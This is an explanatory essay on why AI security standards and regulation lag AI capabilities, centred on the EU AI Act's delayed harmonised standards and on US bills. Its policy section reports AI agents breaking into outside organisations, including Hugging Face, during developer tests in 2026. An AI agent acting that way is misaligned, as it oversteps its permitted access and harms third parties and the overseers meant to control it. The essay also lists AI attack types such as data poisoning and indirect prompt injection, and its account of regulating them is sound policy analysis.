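# Why security standards and regulation lag behind AI capabilities, and how assessors can respond

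## Security standards, regulation, evaluations and the people who assess AI systems

A security standard is a published set of agreed requirements or practices for protecting a system. Committees of engineers, companies and officials have long written standards for software, banks and power stations, and they now write them for artificial intelligence (AI), while legislators draft AI laws. Standards and laws take years to finish, but the abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, change within months. An assessor, the person or body that judges whether a given system is secure enough or safe enough to use, may therefore have to work from requirements written with older systems in mind.

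### Laws, standards, guidance and company policies

Regulation covers more than legislation. *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace* (Leenes, 2019) adopts the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of it as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" towards some goal, whoever makes the attempt. Most AI regulation in this sense takes the form of four kinds of text, which differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

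A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, though a large customer can make it compulsory in practice by refusing to buy from anyone who does not meet it. In official guidance, a regulator explains how it interprets the law. Nobody has to follow it, but Tekla Emborg points out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that non-binding recommendations often influence how people interpret a law's terms. In its own safety policy, a company promises to run certain tests on its models and to respond in certain ways if the results are bad, but it can change the policy itself.

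*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the EU's data protection law, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, with the ethical codes of professional associations, under which the worst penalty is expulsion or a damaged reputation. Sources differ on which documents count as binding law. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for American actuaries, lists standards and guidelines as "hard", or binding, law, but that is true only of those that a legislator or regulator has made compulsory.

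Legislators can give a standard legal weight by tying a law to it. A law may require a product to be "appropriately" secure, which is too vague for engineers to build to. The European Union supplies the detail through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the law. The manufacturer still goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, but can now do so by showing that the product meets the standard. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, relies on this method.

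The arrangement keeps technical detail out of the statute, where it would be hard to change. But until the standard exists, companies have a duty and no agreed way to prove they have met it. A badly drafted link between statute and standard can also stop working when the standard changes. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to place heavier duties on areas that exceeded the ozone limit by more, and it tied the scale to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the way of measuring it, so the scale no longer made sense, and years of litigation and redrafting followed.

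### Two meanings of AI security

"AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from attack. An attacker may steal a copy of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An attacker may also slip corrupted examples into the training data, or hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent follows them.

The phrase can also mean protecting everyone else from what an AI system can do. A model may find software flaws for a criminal, help someone make a weapon or, when it runs as an agent, break into a computer that nobody told it to access.

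The two jobs call for different skills, and a person who is good at one may be a novice at the other. Testing a company's defences against theft is close to ordinary security work, in which someone is hired to try to break in. Testing what a model could do in the wrong hands means measuring its abilities and trying to defeat its safeguards. But the jobs are connected, because a thief who has copied a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

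### Evaluations and assessors

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur criminal break into a hospital's network. The tester starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. The tester can't attack a real hospital, so they build a practice network and have the model attack that instead. This is a proxy task, a safe or cheap substitute for the dangerous one. A model that fails after one careless prompt may succeed after fifty good ones, so the tester then works on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, computing time or further training.

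If the model still fails, the score alone does not show that the amateur would get no useful help from it. The result supports that conclusion only if the practice network resembles a hospital's in the ways that matter, the tester prompted the model at least as well as the criminal would, and the model did not perform below its ability. These conditions are the assumptions of the evaluation. If every new model breaks in every time, the tester has a different problem, called saturation. Scores are then so high that the test can no longer be used to tell models apart or find their limits.

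Several kinds of people assess AI systems. Auditors compare a company's records and practices with written requirements. Outside evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, test the models themselves. Certification bodies certify that a product or an organisation meets a standard; the EU calls one a "notified body" if a member state has designated it to assess conformity under EU law. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, work for a state, but running a test does not by itself give them the power to stop a release. Companies also assess themselves. Emborg notes that all three drafts from which the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act would have had providers of high-risk systems complete their own conformity assessment before going to market.

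Self-assessment has an obvious weakness, but according to Currie and colleagues, many regulators lack the technical expertise to audit models whose inner workings are opaque.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry that control comes too late is much older than AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, whose design people could easily have changed in 1908, before they could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause.

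The bioethicist Wendell Wallach has argued for "upstream" governance, before a technology is entrenched. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, objects that this merely restates the dilemma, because the knowledge needed to govern a technology is missing at that early stage.

Collingridge's own answer was to keep the technology correctable instead of trying to predict its effects. Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several technical options open, preferring designs whose mistakes show quickly and cost little to repair, and avoiding huge projects with long lead times. Collingridge was also wary of experts, whose dogmatism thrives when they face little scrutiny or when their reviewers are not independent. Genus and Stirling cite the example of environmental lead in the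 1930s, when the findings of one leading authority, Kehoe, came to establish a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. That case is a reason for caution about trusting assessors to solve the problem.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but not crippling in practice. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, for example, but control did catch up. The article attributes many of the successes to familiar mechanisms of harm, such as smoke, which regulators already understood when new kinds of factories produced it. Civil aviation and nuclear power did well because a limited number of competent operators worked behind several layers of protection. Control has gone worse where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm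 depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI closely fits this last description. The article counts catching up later as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

Legal scholars later reframed the difficulty as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. In the introduction to the collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011), Andrew Askland observes that regulations often capture "a snapshot of a technology" that is already changing.

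American food law shows how long a rule can stay in force after the science behind it has changed. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996. Rulemaking has also slowed, because agencies now have to support a new rule with much more analysis than they once did.

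AI has increased the pace of change that regulation has to keep up with. By Emborg's figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, and in the last weeks of 2023 negotiators were still fighting over how to include it. Currie and colleagues add a cause that has little to do with speed, which is that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A customer-service chatbot repurposed for mental health advice changes risk category even though its code stays the same.

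### Whether law ought to keep pace

Margan reserves the term "pacing problem" for an "inordinate and unreasonable lag". The word "unreasonable" matters most, because regulators often wait on purpose. A rule that comes too early may stifle something useful or govern a technology that fails. Calling a rule late also presumes that somebody knows when it was due. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) treats regulation as a choice between acting now and deferring. On that view, delay allows harm in the meantime but also gives regulators more information, so it is sometimes worthwhile.

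Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), goes further and argues that law must not try to keep up with technology at all, because its usefulness comes from being general and stable. In Dickinson's history, breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT provoke wonder, then fear, then brittle special rules that entrench the dominant companies. Dickinson considers the general rules of the common law, which judges have built up case by case, to be better tools.

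Judges can stretch old words a long way, and not only in common-law countries. Leenes recounts that after a dentist in The Hague tampered with an electricity meter, the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 1921 that electricity was a "good" that could be stolen. Later courts extended the idea to money in a bank account and, in 1983, to computer data. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that data could not be stolen, because someone whose files are copied still has them. In 2012 it held that a mask and an amulet in an online game could be stolen, since only one player can hold them at a time. The reasoning is sensible at nearly every step, but the courts took thirteen years to settle the question of copied data, which is too slow to help someone deciding this month whether a model is safe to release.

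In *Does Technology Drive Law*, Jones (2017) raises a different objection, arguing that the whole picture of a race is wrong because it treats technology as the force that drives law, when law also shapes technology and what people see as new about it. The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, while Canada refused one under patent legislation with almost identical wording. The technology therefore did not determine what the law had to do, let alone by when. Jones still accepts that a particular technology can create a specific problem that calls for a change in the law.

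That concession matters because complaints about lag often combine several problems. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) separates four: a new technology may need its own rule, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, or they may be obsolete. The objections above apply mainly to a general demand that law keep up, not to these narrower complaints, some of which an assessor can check without a theory of when legislators ought to act. For example, a security requirement is obsolete when a system can fully meet it and still be open to the harm the requirement was meant to prevent.

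### Four views and three questions

People who accept that such requirements exist disagree about the remedy. Some would bind developers now, with rules that legislators design for regular revision. Others would wait to regulate, and rely on voluntary standards and company policies while knowledge accumulates. Some would go further and hold back development until developers can show that their systems are safe, for instance with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Others would rely less on fixed checklists and more on the judgement of expert assessors. Much of the disagreement depends on three questions. The first is how fast tests and requirements go out of date, since a binding rule that is outdated before it takes effect protects nobody. The second is whether anyone can justify the assumptions behind evaluations,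 since every claim to have shown safety depends on them. The third is whether assessors have the access, skill and independence they need, since without these their judgement may be no better than the checklist it replaces.

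## Why standards take so long: the case of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a good case for measuring the lag because its legislators set dates in advance and officials have recorded each one that slipped. The longest delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and biometric identification. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a toy or a medical device, can also be high-risk. Providers of systems in both groups must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and, under Article 15, make their systems accurate, robust and secure against attack.

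### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 postponement

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then rewrote parts of it and added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final text entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later.

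The Commission requested the technical detail before the law was finished. In May 2023 it asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver it by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. The two bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

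The Commission was also late with its own guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 and then a second one, as the technology site FoxxeLabs reported in *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time*. The guidance was still a draft in mid-June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

By then the Commission had asked to delay the high-risk rules. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, described in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, companies would have six months to comply for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. If the tools were still unavailable, the rules would apply anyway on 2 December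 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Negotiators reached agreement in May 2026, and Parliament and the Council approved the text in June. The negotiators dropped the conditional start and made the two long-stop dates fixed, which gave Annex III systems sixteen more months and Annex I systems twelve. In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the legislators attribute the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

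As of the latest official count, in October 2026, the European Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, checks and corrects its products. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, which its *General FAQ* lists as risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Assessors can therefore use a harmonised standard to check how a provider organises its work, but they have none for checking how well the product resists attack.

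Standards for frontier models are even further behind. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission describes the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission states which legal requirements it wants a standard to cover. CEN and CENELEC pass the work to a technical committee, here Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose experts are nominated by national standards bodies. The experts write a draft, and national bodies and other interested parties comment on it during a public enquiry. The committee revises the text, the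 national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not write the text.

A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Commission staff first check it against the law and a list of quality criteria. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of its maker. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it. Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

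The history of EN 18286 shows how long each stage takes. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives the early dates in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the end of the vote.

| Stage | Dates for EN 18286 | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to a registered project | May 2023 to October 2024 | 17 |
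| Drafting | October 2024 to October 2025 | 12 |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
| Revision and formal vote | January to June 2026 | 5 |
| Publication | June to July 2026 | 1 |
| Commission's assessment and citation | July to October 2026 | 3 |

The public enquiry opened after 29 of these 41 months. The formal stages that people usually blame for delays (enquiry, voting, publication and official approval) together took about a year. EN 18286 is also the quickest standard in the set.

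### Where the delay comes from

Standards are adopted by consensus, which is slow to reach in a large group. Consensus requires that no important party maintains a serious objection, so a determined minority can hold a text back. Smith names consensus-building as one cause of the delay and says that few European committees of this kind have been as large or as varied as JTC 21. The best evidence that the procedure itself is slow is the revision of the European cement standard, which Smith notes has been going on for over a decade, even though cement changes slowly.

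Outsiders find it hard to tell whose objections take up the drafting time. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The European Commission responded by citing a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that a small-business organisation chairs the working group behind several of the main drafts. But the Commission also said it had no record of whom the experts work for, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Outsiders therefore cannot check either side's account. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa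 Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness.

A second difficulty is that parts of the AI Act cover areas with little established practice. Engineers normally write a standard by recording what competent people already do, but Smith writes that the EU asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because it rests on a different idea of risk. Broadly, it deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, they still found problems typical of an early draft, including how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards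 fitted together and what each should cover.

The work also stalled because each party needed something from another. The committee received its request fourteen months before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, so it began drafting standards for a law that legislators could still change. Companies waited for the standards, and also for the Commission's guidance, because without it some could not be sure that the high-risk rules applied to them. Niestadt adds that member states were late in designating their supervisory authorities and the bodies that would carry out conformity assessments.

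Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, and these give the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance instead. The gap was therefore partly the Commission's choice, although it had reasons to prefer standards that industry had agreed to.

The evidence that too few qualified people were available is weaker. Smith mentions the standards organisations' limited resources, and the European Commission concedes that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the length and cost of the process. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work. When CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up their most delayed drafts, they turned to experts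 already active on the committee. This is consistent with a shortage, but nobody has published an estimate of how many experts the work needed.

The political reopening of the Act explains at most part of the delay in its standards. CEN and CENELEC had missed both of their 2025 deadlines before the Commission proposed any postponement. The amendment may still have delayed them further in 2026, since it narrowed the definition of a "safety component" and moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime while they were drafting.

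Changes in AI clearly disrupted the law. Negotiators had to make room for general-purpose models late in the process, and in 2026 legislators banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, citing developments since they adopted the Act two years earlier. The effect of these changes on the high-risk standards is harder to see. They appear in neither Smith's list of causes nor the recitals to the postponement, and most of the recorded problems would have arisen even if AI had not changed since 2021. The pace of AI matters more once a standard is finished, because a standard that took three and a half years to write may describe the attacks and defences of the first year of drafting.

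### The cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems

That danger is greatest for prEN 18282, the draft CEN and CENELEC standard on Article 15's security requirement, because attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. Work on it began on 2 October 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute, DIN. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft was due to go out for enquiry on 27 August 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Germany's public enquiry closed on 15 July, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft at €149.80 and up, which may put off a small company or charity that only wants to comment.

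If the draft now progresses as fast as EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC will publish it around January 2027 and the Commission will cite it around April. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about eight months before the rules apply. This estimate is probably optimistic, because this standard has to address attacks, whereas EN 18286 describes procedures.

The draft covers ways of preventing, detecting and responding to attacks specific to AI. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an abstract on an EU-funded standards site, lists them as follows:

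- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data
- model poisoning, which corrupts a ready-made component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, inputs that cause the model to make a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality, such as drawing private training data out of a model
- flaws in the model itself.

Conventional cybersecurity is outside its scope, so an assessor examining a recruitment system would need another standard for the servers it runs on.

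This list is almost word for word the one in Article 15. The Commission's 2021 text named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and the legislators added to it during the negotiations. Even the longer list does not include instructions hidden in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, which became a common way to attack agents while the committee was at work. An assessor could count such instructions as inputs that cause a mistake, but would still lack a test for them, which the standard was supposed to provide.

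The Commission's checklist makes that harder because it calls for reproducible tests. A laboratory can repeat a fixed set of attacks and get the same result each time, but a real attacker can study the defence and try something outside that set. A system may therefore pass every test in the standard and still be vulnerable to an attacker who varies the method, unless the standard also requires testers to search for new attacks. But two competent testers searching for new attacks may well reach different results.

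### What a faster route gives up

ETSI, the third European standards body, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in April 2025, thirteen months before the CEN-CENELEC draft went out for enquiry. It later turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements consist of thirteen principles covering a system's life from design to disposal, with more detailed provisions under each. They apply to AI in general, including generative models, and list hidden instructions among the risks, under the technical term "indirect prompt injection".

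ETSI moved quickly for several reasons. It started from a code of practice that the British government had already put through public consultation and published in January 2025. Its technical committee could approve the first version, a "technical specification", without the enquiry and national votes that a European standard needs. The specification also did not have to satisfy a particular article of a law. And ETSI had set up a group on securing AI in October 2019, according to a European Commission overview of AI standards. That was more than a year and a half before JTC 21 existed.

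In exchange, ETSI gave up mainly legal force. The Commission has not cited ETSI's requirements under the AI Act, so a provider who follows them gains no presumption of conformity. The requirements are also less precise. Under one principle, organisations should make staff aware of AI security threats, and under another they should carry out "appropriate" testing and evaluation. This is sensible advice, but two assessors could disagree about whether a company had followed it, and the Commission's checklist is meant to prevent such disagreements. Someone who has to review a system this month will still get more use from an imprecise document that names current attacks than from a precise but unfinished one, though a regulator would need the precise one to prove a breach in court.

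CEN and CENELEC have since tried their own fast route. In October 2025 they put a small group of experts in charge of the six most delayed drafts and allowed the committee to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry came out in favour. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) acknowledges that, without a vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus.

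Their worry matters more for a harmonised standard than for an ordinary one. Once the Commission cites a standard, the authorities have to show that a product which meets it still breaks the law. If the committee publishes a cybersecurity standard with a gap that somebody pointed out during the enquiry, a provider can rely on the flawed text until a correction has gone through the same committee. The main remaining safeguard is then the Commission's review before citation. EN 18286 avoided this problem because it went to a formal vote after all.

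### Two readings of the postponement

Companies mostly saw the postponement as unavoidable because they could not prepare for rules whose technical content did not yet exist, and small firms could not risk guessing. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available. Niestadt reports that two telecoms associations asked for a year after that point. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

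The claim that compliance was impossible is exaggerated, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the Act allows providers of most Annex III systems to assess themselves without them. These providers would have had to build their own argument that they met the law, which costs more and carries more risk. The claim is much stronger for biometric systems. Under Article 43, their providers can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise they need a notified body. With no standards or common specifications and few notified bodies, some of them might have had no lawful way to bring a new product to market.

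Civil society groups drew the opposite lesson. Before the Commission published its proposal, campaigners and trade unions urged it in a public letter to stop any attempt to reopen the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, among other changes. People screened by an AI system for a job or a loan have to wait sixteen months longer for the protections that legislators had promised them. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical, so nobody weighed the savings to business against the harm that might occur during the delay.

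Their case is stronger because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the provider later makes a significant change to the design. The European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed in the 2026 amendment that one lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. They also delayed the start date, so the exemption now covers another sixteen months of Annex III products. Many AI systems change often enough to lose the exemption, but a provider who wants to keep it has a reason not to improve an old design.

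The criticism that the postponement rewards lateness applies more to the Commission's proposal than to the final law. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that the rules will bind. Under the proposal's conditional start, slow drafting would have given those companies more time, up to the long-stop date. There is no evidence that anyone delayed on purpose, but this was a poor incentive to write into law, and the legislators were right to remove it. Fixed dates will press the drafters to finish only if companies believe the dates will hold, and legislators have just moved one six days before it fell due.

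## The case for binding rules now, with revision built in

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical detail was not ready. Supporters of immediate binding rules think a law should set the duty at once and leave the parts that go out of date fastest to a document that can be revised without new legislation, so they do not conclude that the EU legislated too early.

### Why promises may not hold

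A company can easily keep a promise to test its models as long as the tests go well. If a test goes badly a week before a launch, keeping the promise means holding back a product while competitors sell theirs, and the company is free to rewrite its own policy instead. A law gives the company more reason to delay the launch, because competitors have the same duty and a breach carries a penalty. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress already tried letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media, and that this approach failed.

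Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of September both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to slow down, and OpenAI had suspended the training of its strongest models. But they did so in a month of public alarm, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. No law requires them to keep their promises once the public loses interest, or requires a rival to join them.

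The European Commission has since found voluntary cooperation insufficient in one case. During tests in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A company that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine.

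The statute should contain what changes slowly, such as who is responsible for what result and who may inspect. Tests, thresholds and lists of known attacks belong in documents that are easier to amend. Congress took 38 years to update the Delaney Clause, its ban on food additives that cause cancer, but an agency can often revise a technical list in months.

### Six devices for revisable rules

An outcome-based duty sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, frontier models) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". If thieves find a new way to steal a model's weights, the duty covers it immediately. But somebody has to decide what "adequate" means, and a company may not find out that it guessed wrong until it is investigated.

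Legislators can let an agency amend a law's numerical thresholds and the lists in its technical annexes. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can change that figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The figure has to be adjustable because computing is only a proxy for ability. If developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Legislators also have to keep the original number out of the rest of the statute, which Congress failed to do with its ozone limit.

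Review dates and expiry clauses force a decision about a rule at a fixed time. Under a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Department of Energy would run an AI testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI.

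An expiry clause is stricter, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. A draft US bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on frontier model development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Expiry limits the damage from a bad rule but can remove a good one by accident. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 while Congress was deadlocked over the budget.

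A code of practice describes one accepted way to meet a legal duty. A company can follow the code or show that another method works equally well. Independent experts began drafting the EU's code for general-purpose models at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code was about ten weeks late, but it took a little over nine months, compared with 41 months for the EU's first harmonised AI standard. The experts consulted nearly a thousand participants but did not need their agreement, and no national bodies had to vote.

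Incident reports can show that a rule has failed without waiting for its scheduled review. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. It must also reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. But no kind or number of incidents obliges the Commission to reopen the code itself. A stronger code would specify which incidents, or how many, require this and give the Commission a deadline to respond.

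A regulator with the power to test models can check for itself whether a requirement still works. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, demand technical access to it and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Without this power, officials would depend on companies to tell them when a requirement has stopped working.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

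The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, combine most of these devices. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The code's safety and security chapter spells out these last duties. Each company writes a framework that sets out how it will identify risks and which levels it will not accept, then applies the framework to its models. The framework must cover four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters asked for "state-of-the-art" evaluations rather than specific tests, which would soon have gone out of date. This wording will stay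 current, but the assessor has to know what the state of the art is.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta would have had no further obligations under a purely voluntary scheme, but it still has all its legal duties under the AI Act and has to find its own way to prove that it meets them.

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

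The Commission sent its first formal requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. It also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

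On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's more cautious public position that it has only asked for information and is studying the replies. The Commission has made no finding against either company.

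### The dispute over the research exemption

Both breaches happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act therefore does not cover them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. Legislators wanted to keep regulators out of laboratories because they assumed that a model could do little harm before its release.

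The Commission can reply with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested this kind of argument when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company has acted in the real world, though its developer did not plan a test there.

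Neither reading is clearly right. The Commission's case is stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale there. If the company had never released the model, it can argue that it was not yet the model's "provider" and so had no Article 55 duties to breach.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the case for revisable rules. The Commission can update a threshold or encourage a new code, but it cannot extend the law to an activity that legislators left out. Only Parliament and the Council can do that, through the slow procedure that these devices were meant to avoid. Legislators who want a law to last therefore need to define its scope broadly and be more careful with exemptions than with technical detail.

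### Three bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up only voluntary reviews of new frontier models. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

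| Bill | Who tests | What the government could block | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revision) | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | In the July version, through continuing assessments and audits, with reports after incidents |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model that lacks approval | Before release |
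| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that the Commerce Secretary considers unacceptably dangerous | Before internal or external use; most measures start after 18 months, emergency halts almost at once |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs government approval before a release. Under a power to block, a release goes ahead unless the government stops it. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow, because its delay holds up the developer under licensing but leaves the public exposed if releases go ahead by default.

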